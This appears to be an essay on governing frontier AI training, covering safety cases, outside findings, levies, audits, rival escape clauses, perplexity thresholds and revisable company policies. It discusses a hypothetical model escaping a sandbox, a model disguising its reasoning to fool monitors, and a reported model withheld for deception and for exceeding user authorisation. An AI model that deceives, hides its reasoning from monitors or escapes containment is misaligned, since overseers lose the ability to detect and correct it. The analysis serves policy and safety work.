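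Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time he worried that losing the clear thresholds could let danger build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Other critics, on AI safety forums, thought safety advocates had spent years on company policies when they could have pressed lawmakers for liability rules or limits on data centres. Defenders replied that lawmakers had been even less willing to slow AI directly, and that the habit of testing for dangers and adding safeguards had changed how companies behave. GovAI gives this reply some support by crediting company frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

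### Safety cases

Under an if-then commitment, a developer can continue until a test suggests danger, whereas a *safety case* requires the developer to argue that the next step is safe before taking it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did.

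Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. But writing a safety case doesn't guarantee safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, though engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company that has already booked the computers for its next training run could easily make the same mistake.

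OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities appear at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not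 the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but still doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI named the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision didn't rest with one layer of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because the attempt is evidence about the model, and the safeguard's success does little to weaken that evidence.

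By 18 November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from there to release. In September OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. This is good evidence that test results can affect a release, although OpenAI's own staff made the judgment.

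### How an outside finding could stop a run

A simple safety case shows how an outside researcher could have the same effect. A developer decides that it will accept at most a 1% chance of a serious escape during a training run. It estimates a 10% chance that the model will try to escape, a 20% chance that monitoring will miss the attempt, and a 25% chance that the sandbox will then fail to hold it:

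0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.5%

The run can go ahead. Then a university group shows that a model can disguise its reasoning so well that the monitoring misses 60% of attempts. The risk rises to 1.5%, and the developer has to stop until it repairs the monitoring and somebody repeats the test. The group could also dispute how the developer calculated the risk, because a model that can fool the monitoring may also be good at breaking out of the sandbox. If the sandbox fails 75% of the time when the monitoring has been fooled, the risk is 1.5% even when the monitoring works as well as the developer thought.

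Findings of this sort already exist, such as the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring. Zvi reports that Apollo's current assessment at OpenAI covers the claim that the company could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. But OpenAI describes these assessments as "complementing" its safety cases, which is weaker than promising to stop a run if Apollo finds the claim false.

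To give outsiders that power, a developer would have to publish the main claims in its safety case and say in advance what evidence would defeat them. It would also have to let someone outside the training team decide whether a finding met that standard. Some grantees could then influence whether development continues without special access. For example, if a theorist showed that an oversight method fails under conditions the developer expects to encounter, the developer would have to address the finding before continuing development.

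Even if a monitor catches all of 100 planted attempts, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. With no failures, three divided by the number of tests gives an approximate 95% upper bound on that rate. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than one attempt in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a model might behave differently in a real attempt than in a planted one.

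### A levy on developers

Governments could fund outside research through a compulsory levy on developers, which would stop a company from choosing the recipients or withdrawing its support after bad news. In April 2025, Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a levy that pays for research, prevention and treatment. Online operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and a fifth of the levy goes to research.

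The same 1.1% rate on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion would have raised $143 million, about 19 times its grant to The Alignment Project. A rate of just under 0.3% would have paid for another fund the size of The Alignment Project every year. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from the use of their models, which would have raised up to $390 million from OpenAI. But he wanted governments to redistribute the money to people, not spend it on alignment.

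A levy solves much of the independence problem, but by itself it is another input measure. From 1983, American electricity companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power towards disposing of their waste. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014 after losing in court. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent repository, and its reactors have kept producing waste. An alignment levy could likewise build up a large fund while alignment remains unsolved and development continues.

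Lawmakers might try to fix this with a lower rate for developers whose safety cases pass an independent review, but people can treat a charge as permission. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that more parents collected their children late after a group of Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for lateness. A developer earning tens of billions of dollars might similarly pay the higher rate and train the model anyway. If the danger is serious enough, the law has to provide a way to stop the training run.

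### Required audits

An audit puts someone other than the developer in charge of checking. Illinois lawmakers took this approach in SB 315, and the technology executives who signed September's agreement with President Trump voluntarily accepted independent auditors. An audit's usefulness depends on the standard the auditor applies. If she checks only whether a company followed its own policy, a company with a weak policy can pass easily.

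It also matters who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central pool, and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Training runs are harder to audit than factory emissions, but the experiment is a good argument for spending some of a levy on auditors.

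Existing laws rely more on disclosure than on permission. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

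Developers now ask for more regulation. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national rules based on capability, and would support state laws in the meantime. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Florida's attorney general tried a quicker route in September, asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Zvi wasn't sure the case had merit, and a judge may be poorly placed to decide when a model is safe enough.

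### Rivals outside the rule

A company that accepts a strict condition may lose ground to one that doesn't. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI has a similar clause, quoted by AiNews, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed.

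Such clauses are understandable, but they make the system depend on its least reliable member. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of keeping its commitment, the chance that at least one breaks it is 41%, and the other four may then be free to do the same. A better clause would let a developer match a rival only as far as necessary and require it to publish the evidence that the rival broke its commitment first.

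Shared rules are a more complete answer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, and cited the cost to OpenAI of its September pause. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that Pachocki had called a week earlier for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these requirements.

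### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Altman and Brockman want to define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and, unlike ordinary tests, doesn't run out of hard questions.

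But developers split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −400. A model that splits the passage into 250 pieces has a perplexity of about 5.0, while one that splits it into 200 has a perplexity of about 7.4. Only one of them could count as having passed a threshold, even though they predict the passage equally well. Developers could fix this by measuring prediction per letter, but they would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

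Other problems are harder to fix. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at acting in the world, so OpenAI would use other evaluations as well. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

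Even a perfectly measured threshold has to be strict enough. Unlike a fixed cap on capability, a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per model, leaves room for risk compensation. Risk also adds up across models. Ten models with independent 1% risks have a total risk of about 9.6%, so a regulator would have to limit the total as well as the risk of each model.

### Rules that change when they begin to bind

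Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025. The changelog in version 3.4 lists five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework in August, just as a model approached the Critical level.

Companies can have good reasons to revise their commitments often. Karnofsky described the early commitments as experiments and expected many of them to look ill-conceived within a year or two. OpenAI was tightening its controls in August after a real failure, whereas Anthropic removed a promise to stop. But a company that can strengthen its rules can also weaken them, and under pressure it will find it easier to see the flaws in a rule that is about to cost it money.

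California's law only partly deals with this. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it can weaken the framework and then comply with the weaker one. A stronger rule would let developers tighten their commitments immediately but make them wait a year before loosening any. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, a promise made today would still bind a company when its models could handle tasks eight times as long. If the promise turned out to be a mistake, a regulator could release all developers from it at once, so no company would gain by asking first.
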